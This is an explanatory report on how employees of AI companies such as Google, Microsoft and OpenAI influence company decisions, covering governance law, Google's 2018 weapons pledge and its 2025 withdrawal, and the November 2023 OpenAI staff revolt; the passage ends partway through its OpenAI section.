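# How employees of AI companies can gain lasting influence over company decisions

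## How AI companies are governed and where employees' leverage comes from

Since 2018, employees of AI companies have used petitions, open letters and threats to resign to change what their employers build, whom they sell to and who runs them. These companies are chiefly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Staff have won a good deal this way, but not all of it lasted. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in 2025. Such a pledge is a voluntary commitment, a policy that a company chooses to adopt and is free to change. A durable check is a way to influence or stop company decisions that remains in place unless someone besides management agrees to remove it. US employees start without one because of company law and employment law.

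### Who decides what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a company's business, or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Every other US state has an equivalent rule, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook.

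In practice, boards let the chief executive and other managers decide which models to train, which contracts to sign and whom to hire. The board sets long-term strategy, oversees the managers and can dismiss them. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company rather than for the group that chose them. But according to the state of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, judges will not second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out to be unwise.

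Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, but they do not run the company. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director with or without cause, so whoever has that majority ultimately controls the board. That may not be whoever invested the most money, because many technology companies issue several classes of shares and leave most of the votes with the founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet. At Anthropic, a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, so public investors cannot change the outcome of those votes.

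Some AI companies give a charity or a trust power over who sits on the board. Delaware law lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board in this way, and a nonprofit foundation has comparable power over OpenAI's. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's trustees choose directors but have no authority over daily operations or strategy.

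A company could use the same device to let its staff elect a director, though US law does not require it. Anthropic gives employees a more limited vote. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares that carries no financial rights and lets them vote only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this vote may matter because he reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, though employees cannot do so alone.

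Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are also public benefit corporations, US for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, who would seem to include employees. But employees lack standing, the legal right to bring a court case to enforce a duty or promise. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that Delaware reserves such suits for shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them. A well-paid researcher might own $2 million in shares, but would then be suing as an investor, and judges defer to directors on how to balance the competing interests. With a charity, usually only its directors and the state attorney general can sue.

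### At-will employment

An employee's own contract adds little leverage. In every state except Montana, employment is at-will by default, so an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and the worker may leave just as freely. The employer may also change pay and conditions without notice, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) guide to at-will employment. The two sides can agree to different terms. Senior executives often negotiate their own, and union contracts usually allow dismissal only for cause.

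There are exceptions, but they do not cover disagreement over strategy. *Termination guidance for employers*, a US government page, lists discrimination, retaliation against workers who report illegal or unsafe practices, and dismissal for refusing to do something illegal. Selling AI to an army is ordinarily lawful, so these exceptions usually do not protect an engineer who refuses to work on such a contract.

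Company policies offer less protection than they appear to. Courts in many states sometimes treat a handbook or written assurance as an implied contract, but NCSL notes that employers can prevent this by stating that their policies create no contractual rights and by reserving the power to modify them at any time. Employers can do the same with an ethics policy that staff have won by petition.

US employees have no vote on company decisions by default and no general right to hear about them in advance, so those who want a say have to get the company to give them one. In several European countries, employees elect some of the board.

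### What employees can use, and what weakens it

Employees influence company decisions through leverage, the harm they can do to a company, mainly by leaving, refusing work or speaking publicly. This harm can be unusually great at AI companies because so few people can do the most valuable work. The law firm Goodwin argues in *Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025) that the shortage has shifted the balance of power in the industry. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model. That figure is an anecdote, and the investor concedes that the number has grown. The investor also puts pay for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more, and Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that the top packages had reached hundreds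 of millions of dollars by October 2026. Companies would be unlikely to pay this much for people they could easily replace.

Some employees have much more of this leverage than others. A company can replace a recruiter or a contracts lawyer far more easily than a researcher who knows how to train its largest model. The leverage also depends on whether rivals are hiring. When there are fewer openings or more qualified applicants, employees who resign are easier to replace and have more trouble finding another job.

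Automation could have the same effect. Some researchers believe their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time, because AI systems may take over more of the work of developing new models, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The investor writing for Brookings had predicted the opposite, that the builders' power would grow with the technology. Neither source provides measurements. The people Axios described in August 2026 were worried about the future but could still choose their employer.

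One resignation may delay one project by some months. Repeated departures do more harm, since research teams depend on trust and shared knowledge, and those who stay become unsettled. A collective exit, in which many employees jointly threaten to resign unless the company meets a demand, concentrates this harm in a few days. OpenAI's staff used such a threat in November 2023 to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. The threat is hard to organize because hundreds of people have to want the same thing badly enough to quit over it, and it helps greatly if another employer will take them all. Leaving also doesn't necessarily stop the work. Brookings' investor observes that when people resign over a company's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

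An employee gives up less by refusing an assignment than by resigning, and the refusal can delay a particular project, at least where few colleagues have the skills to do the work. But the company can reassign the work and, under at-will employment, dismiss the person who refused if it is willing to lose them.

Employees also see safety tests, customer lists and internal disagreements long before regulators or journalists do, and some have large audiences. Curi describes loose company policies that let researchers criticise rivals and air their views on social media. A company that needs recruits, customers and friendly officials has reason to care what its employees write. But those policies are also voluntary commitments. Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to disclose company information, including much of what outsiders would most want to know, and non-disparagement clauses can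 forbid criticism even by former employees. A company can also dismiss employees for disclosing information, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with three employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

Employees' shares give them little voting power where founders hold a majority of the votes, and can also discourage them from resigning. Shares granted as pay usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. An employee with $5 million in unvested shares would have to give them up to resign on principle. Employers use this deliberately. Mondaq's copy of the Goodwin article describes longer vesting periods and deals that restart the vesting clock for key staff. Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers have negotiated favourable vesting schedules, so vesting is probably least effective at keeping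 the people whose departure would hurt most. Staff whose shares have vested and who can sell them have less to fear from quitting. More of Anthropic's employees should reach that position now that the company has gone public, in the November 2026 listing that *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes.

Owning shares may also change what employees want. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders". They stand to gain from growth as investors do, but they can also cripple the company by withholding their labour or computing power. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from profit-seeking shareholders, then gave shares to employees and suppliers with far more power to press for profit. The chapter applies the idea to the 2023 revolt, but describes its account of motives there as speculation. Share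 ownership doesn't fully explain what employees do, because they have also campaigned against contracts that would have made their own stock more valuable. But employees who have leverage won't necessarily use it to push for caution.

### Why companies take concessions back

In a hypothetical case, a company could win a $200 million contract, but its staff petition against it. Management expects 100 engineers to quit if the company signs, and estimates that each departure would cost $3 million in recruitment, delay and lost work. The total loss of $300 million would exceed the value of the contract by $100 million, so the company turns it down and announces a policy against such work.

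Two years later the customer offers $1 billion. The same 100 engineers would leave if the company signed, which would still cost it $300 million, but the deal would now bring a net gain of $700 million, so the company drops the policy and signs.

The contract does not have to grow for this to happen. Suppose it is still worth $200 million but jobs elsewhere have become scarce and only 50 engineers would go. Their departure costs $150 million, and the company signs. Or all 100 would go, but AI tools have cut the cost of replacing each of them to $1 million, and again it signs. The concession holds only while

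number who would leave × cost of each departure > value of the contract

and staff control at most the first of these quantities. Management need not have lied when it made the promise. It made the cheaper choice on both occasions.

The number of employees who would leave also tends to fall on its own. Those who object most strongly are the most likely to leave after a dispute, and their replacements did not take part in the original campaign. The company can speed up this decline by hiring people who already agree with it, and Brookings' investor sees a temptation to do so at some AI laboratories.

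Competition pushes in the same direction. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time "amoral drift", and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter explains their reasoning. A bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping a costly social commitment. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the matter, feels no responsibility for the result, and sells. Directors expect such a bid and drop the commitment first. A hostile bidder cannot win where founders hold most of the votes, so this exact sequence does not threaten Anthropic or Alphabet. They still have to compete for customers, and the smaller AI companies have needed enormous amounts of outside capital and computing power.

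Actual decisions are harder to analyse than the sum above, because executives may share their employees' objections or have other reasons to give way. Curi reports that OpenAI's researchers and other staff say they helped move the company towards accepting regulation, but also that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents. If outside pressure was the main cause of the change, the change depends on that pressure continuing, and the staff have less leverage than they think.

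If the promise were enforceable, and breaking the policy also required the invented company to pay $800 million in compensation, signing would cost it $1.1 billion in total. It would then reject the $1 billion offer but accept one of $1.2 billion. If the contract instead needed the consent of people management could not appoint or dismiss, no amount of money would be enough by itself.

### Judging whether a gain will last

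Four questions help to separate a durable check from a promise.

1. Who can revoke the gain? It may be the chief executive alone, the board, the shareholders, the other party to a contract, or only a legislature.
2. By what procedure? Management can rewrite a policy in an afternoon. Amending a charter takes a shareholder vote, which is a serious obstacle where ownership is scattered and a much smaller one where the founders hold a majority.
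3. Who can enforce it? A promise to employees is worth more if they, their union or a regulator can go to court over it. If only the directors have standing, the people who broke the promise may be the only ones able to object.
4. Does it survive a change of leaders, owners or labour market? A sympathetic chief executive may leave, a buyer may have other plans, and rivals may stop hiring.

The invented company's policy does badly on all four. Management could revoke it alone, just by announcing it, and nobody could enforce it. How long it lasted depended on the labour market and the price of the contract.

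### Five kinds of right

Employees who ask for "a say" may mean quite different things, and companies can satisfy the demand with the weakest of them.

| Right | What employees gain | What management can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be heard | Management must listen to their views before it decides | Decide as it had planned |
| To be informed | Management must give them certain facts, such as who a customer is or what a safety test found | Go ahead, and often require secrecy |
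| To refuse | An individual may decline certain work without punishment | Give the work to somebody else |
| To speak outside | An employee may take certain concerns to a regulator or the public without punishment | Go ahead, and face the investigation or the publicity |
| To block | A decision needs the consent of employees or their representatives | Revise the proposal, or try to get rid of the right |

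These rights depend on one another to some extent. An engineer cannot refuse to work for a military customer without knowing who the customer is. If enough people with rare skills refuse, the project stops because they are hard to replace, and the right to refuse only protects their jobs in the meantime. A board seat for employees, which Brookings' investor suggests staff lobby for, brings information and a vote. It gives employees the power to block decisions only if they choose enough of the directors or the charter gives their director a veto. The same investor mentions works councils, the elected staff bodies found in some other countries, chiefly as a way to advise executives.

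A right's strength doesn't determine how long it lasts. If a chief executive promises staff a veto, they have the strongest right in the table, but a successor can cancel it. A law that protects employees who report to a regulator doesn't let them stop a contract, but no chief executive can repeal it.

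## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, employees won Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons by protesting against a single military contract. Management withdrew the pledge on its own authority in February 2025.

### Project Maven and the 2018 petition

In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage and could help the military choose targets. Google supplied some of the technology, and its role became public in March 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. By mid-May nearly 4,000 had signed, according to Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018).

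The signatories asked Google to cancel the contract. They also asked it to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

Google first defended the work. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a company-wide meeting, and the company called its contribution "non-offensive", according to a New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. A spokesman said most people had signed before Google could explain the project.

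About a dozen employees then resigned, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* (2018). Gizmodo knew of no earlier mass resignation at Google over a business decision. Google had roughly 85,000 employees, so bad publicity and possible further resignations were a greater threat to it than the loss of these employees.

Nine influential engineers in the cloud division put pressure on Google from within by refusing to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a system from outside networks and would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) lists the refusal among the protests of June 2018.

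At the start of June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. That was less than the cancellation they had asked for. The concession was also cheap, because press reports put the contract's value at between $9 million and $15 million, though some managers had hoped it would lead to much bigger ones. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

### What the pledge covered

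Google published its AI Principles within days of confirming that decision, as AP reported. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google set out seven aims and then listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
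2. Weapons, and anything else if its "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help others to injure them.
3. Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The pledge was much narrower than what the petitioners had asked for, which was that Google stay out of warfare technology altogether. Google said in the same post that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It would also consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one, which left room to sell an army the same cloud services it sold to other customers.

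Google alone decided what the pledge meant. It had called its work on Maven non-offensive, so the pledge, as Google interpreted it, might not have ruled out the Maven contract that prompted it.

### The removal in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google published a shorter version of the Principles without the four exclusions. A copy of the page archived on 30 January still included them (Tiku and De Vynck, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). The new text names no application that Google will refuse. It promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025).

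Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims that include supporting national security (Fortune, 2025). They also said the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). When Love, Solon and Alba asked for comment for their article *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025), a spokesperson sent them the post.

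Hassabis later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because they had always been based on the requirement that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned, objects that a company that decides case by case has not committed itself to anything. The 2018 text supports Turner on weapons, because it applied the test of benefits against risks only to the first exclusion, on overall harm, and ruled out weapons and unlawful surveillance outright.

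### How management could withdraw it

Google made the pledge voluntarily, in a blog post rather than a contract with its employees, and in that post it announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". An employee who had joined Google because of the pledge would probably have had no legal case against the company for dropping it. US consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead the public, which might have mattered if Google had built weapons while still advertising the pledge, but the law allows a company to announce a new policy.

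Nobody outside management had to approve the change. Pichai, the chief executive, had announced the Principles, and two other executives announced their replacement. Google did not need a shareholder vote, which Page and Brin could have decided anyway.

Staff had no right to be consulted or warned. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained to Wired that the company had dropped the commitment without input from employees or the public.

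An older promise was legally firmer. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the sale agreement barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, according to a statement by Hassabis quoted in Transformer, an AI policy publication. But the parties to the agreement could agree to change it or choose not to enforce it, and DeepMind's employees were not among them. By 2025 Hassabis, one of the founders who sold DeepMind, was the Google executive explaining why military work was acceptable.

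### What had changed since 2018

Military work had become much more valuable. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms like Google's for classified work. An engineer who left Google over its work for the Pentagon would therefore find that most of the obvious alternatives worked for the Pentagon too. Anthropic had refused such terms, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

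Politics changed too. Hassabis cited a more dangerous world in which democratic values might not prevail. In the interview that Turner quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said he had no inside information but suspected that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused weapons work. Both explanations could be true, and either would have made Google less willing to turn down the Pentagon.

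Google had meanwhile become less tolerant of protest. In November 2019 it fired four employees who had been active in staff campaigns, including one against work for US border authorities. In December it fired a fifth, who had written a browser pop-up reminding colleagues of their right to organize. Google said the employees had broken its security rules, but they said it was punishing them for organizing. In 2020 lawyers for the US labour board accused Google of firing some of them illegally.

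Google dismissed more employees in 2024. That April, staff occupied offices in New York and California to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. It said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity, which the organizers disputed. Pichai told staff in a memo that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

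Employees learned from these cases that Google would dismiss dozens of people within days over a protest about a customer. It might not have dismissed the Maven petitioners, because signing a letter is far less disruptive than occupying an office.

Google also made it harder for staff to organize. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The former employee also thought that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff across the industry. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) reports that some technology companies' contracts now contain clauses that bar them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. Such a clause gives the customer an enforceable promise, which the Maven petitioners never had.

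### The April 2026 letter and the classified agreement

Staff began campaigning again in February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. In a day or two, Turner collected about 250 signatures for a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner had concluded that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing Dean would seriously hurt the company. Turner thought a coalition of several senior people would be easier to break up, because Google could offer a few of them large bonuses to stay.

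Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner saw no evidence that Dean had threatened to leave. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal under which Google would require human control over each use of force, refuse to profile people from bulk data, and set up a seven-member review body to advise on military contracts. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they had not done so when Google signed. This is one participant's account, and much of it concerns private conversations that outsiders cannot check.

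On Monday 27 April more than 560 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The signatories soon numbered more than 600 and included senior leaders, according to Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026). Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that Monday, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), so management can hardly have considered the letter before signing.

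By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. That was roughly 0.5% of a workforce that had grown to about 190,000, compared with nearly 5% in 2018, when 4,000 signed. Staff may have cared less than in 2018, but the smaller share does not prove it. The researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the letter or the deal, because Google had announced neither the negotiations nor the signing. Turner, who had campaigned on the issue for two months, learned of the deal late at night from a group chat.

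Google amended an existing contract so that the Pentagon may now use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that this would require Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use. Google said it was proud to support national security as part of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

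The 2018 pledge might not have prevented this agreement. Google could have argued that the exclusion did not apply because it was supplying a general-purpose model, whose principal purpose is not to injure people. But the pledge also covered a technology's "implementation", so staff could have asked how Google would keep its promise if it didn't know what the military was doing with the model. Staff could no longer make that argument after February 2025.

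A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, 2026). By August, several employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for leaving (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, left over Google's military contracts with the US and Israel (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month over similar concerns.

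According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report, Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI Principles, has channels where employees can raise concerns safely, and forbids retaliation. Google did not offer to change the agreement.

### What the petition achieved

The Maven petitioners ended Google's part in one project and obtained a public pledge that lasted six years and eight months. They may also have influenced a much larger decision, Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its new Principles, but it also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have lost the contract anyway.

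The pledge did not stop Google from serving militaries. Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, while the pledge was in force, and Biddle reports that the Israeli military and weapons manufacturers use the services. Employees also still had to fight each new project separately. Two months after Google published the Principles, they were protesting against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google eventually abandoned. Belfield quotes an email in which two of them called this way of restraining the company "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

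The petition's effect on Google's reputation outlasted the pledge. In March 2026 some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Dean's signature on the court brief added to their doubts, but the Pentagon signed a deal with Google the following month.

Google also still turns down some work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. It isn't clear whether the events of 2018 influenced the review, and management decides when to hold such a review and whether to follow it.

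### Microsoft in 2025

Protesters at Microsoft wanted the company to end all its work for the Israeli military. In April 2025 two employees interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and in May an engineer, Joe Lopez, interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft dismissed all three. It also announced in May that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

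On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Within ten days Microsoft ordered a new review by an outside law firm. Later that month protesters set up a camp at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed at least four more employees that month. On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry but kept its other contracts with the country.

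The order of events suggests that the reporting was the immediate cause. Months of protest had led to a review that cleared Microsoft. The journalists then provided specific evidence that a customer was breaking the company's ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft withdrew only services connected with the reporting and did not meet the protesters' wider demand.

But employees contributed to the reporting, because the journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. The protests had also made the subject newsworthy and kept executives' attention on it. Without them, Microsoft might have responded more slowly or done less, though this can't be tested.

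Microsoft could act because its terms of service forbade what the customer was doing. Google's agreement with the Pentagon gives the company no right to stop a lawful use, even after a similar revelation.

In November 2025 Microsoft added a channel called Trusted Technology Review to its internal reporting system. It lets employees raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how the company develops its technology or how customers use it. This gives employees a right to be heard, though Microsoft can close the channel.

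### What studies of these campaigns found

Researchers have collected many cases of protest by technology workers, but the three main studies do not give a success rate.

| Study | Cases | How the researchers found them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Prominent campaigns by AI researchers and staff, 2013 to 2019 | Chosen as illustrations | Not a full list, and weighted towards well-known successes |
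| Nedzhvetskaya and Tan | 25 collective actions involving AI, out of more than 300 in the technology industry, 2010 to 2020 | Mostly English-language news | Actions that the press did not report, and most of those outside North America and Europe |
| Abdalla | 153 actions by individuals or groups at Google and Microsoft, up to March 2025 | US newspapers | Every other company, and anything editors ignored |

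Belfield attributed the early successes to the scarcity of AI experts and to their shared values, and warned that both might weaken as more people entered the field. That explanation was reasonable in 2020. Companies have since offered the best researchers far more money, yet Google's staff did worse in 2026 than in 2018. Scarcity alone evidently does not give employees control over military contracts, at least when nearly all the leading employers have signed similar ones.

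Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list also makes Maven look unusual. It includes four letters that Microsoft staff wrote between 2018 and 2020 against government contracts, concerning immigration enforcement, JEDI, army headsets and the Seattle police. Microsoft went ahead with the work or the bid each time. After the last letter, it stopped selling facial-recognition software to US police. The signatories had not specifically asked for this, and the decision also followed weeks of nationwide protests over police violence.

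The newest count, by Abdalla, covers 153 reported employee actions. Abdalla writes that successes have become "increasingly infrequent", but did not record how each action ended. The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, perhaps because companies frightened employees off or because newspapers lost interest. Abdalla cannot separate the two explanations. Leaks to the press and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of the total. Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in protests to rank tactics, and five completed the full exercise. They generally rated quitting as risky and not very effective, and rated public leaks and disruptive protests as having more impact. The rankings are activists' opinions, and Abdalla openly favours more radical tactics.

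*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), an interview study of 44 US organizers, found that retaliation, including dismissal, was becoming more common. Organizers are the most likely to face retaliation, so their accounts do not show how often employees in general are punished for objecting.

A success rate based on press reports could be too high or too low. The reports miss objections that managers hear and ignore, which would make protest look more effective than it is. They also miss projects that a company quietly drops after staff object, which would make protest look less effective. A company can give an unrelated reason for such a decision, as Google did when it withdrew from the drone contest. Calculating the real rate would require companies' internal records of both kinds of case.

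## The OpenAI staff threat to resign in November 2023

In November 2023, about 97% of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By comparison, Google's petitioners never exceeded about 5% of its workforce. Within five days, OpenAI's board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. No other collective resignation in the AI industry, threatened or actual, has won so much so quickly, but employees gained no right to a say in later decisions.

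Many of the details came out only in 2025 and 2026, through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

### The five days

OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a profit-making company. The charity's board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, the other four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. OpenAI's announcement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications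 with the board".

The directors had a more detailed case against Altman than they published. Sutskever had sent the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

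The board made Murati interim chief executive. She told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, about Altman's dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before he learned of it. Brockman resigned that night, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that the company would hire Altman and key members of the team.

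The staff letter came out on Monday. Its signatories wanted the directors to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. Otherwise, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signatories "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, and would do so "imminently". Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

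Early reports counted more than 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though other outlets' counts differ slightly. Those demanding Altman's return now included Sutskever, who had written the memo against him, and Murati, who had been the main source of its evidence. Sutskever also said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, as Fortune (2023) reported.

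On Tuesday Altman negotiated over a new board while consulting Microsoft's executives by text about who should sit on it. Nadella rejected two candidates because of their ties to competitors. One was Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven dispute. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also objected to her with a "strong strong no." Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a board seat. He testified in May 2026 that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that OpenAI's board could have ignored them, GeekWire reported from the trial.

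OpenAI announced the settlement that night. Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman later resumed his post as president, but neither regained his board seat at first. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo stayed, although the staff had demanded that every director resign. Altman also agreed to an investigation, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board.

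### Why the threat worked so fast

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Microsoft estimated that hiring the 770 employees and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million each. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was not his preferred outcome, but that seeing them join competitors would have been worse. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Salesforce was also recruiting them.

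Many of the staff did not want to work for Microsoft, which they considered bureaucratic. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), summarising interviews by Business Insider, reports that they used Microsoft's job offer to pressure the board. Nobody can know how many would have left. The board had to guess, and it would have lost the company if it had wrongly assumed they would stay.

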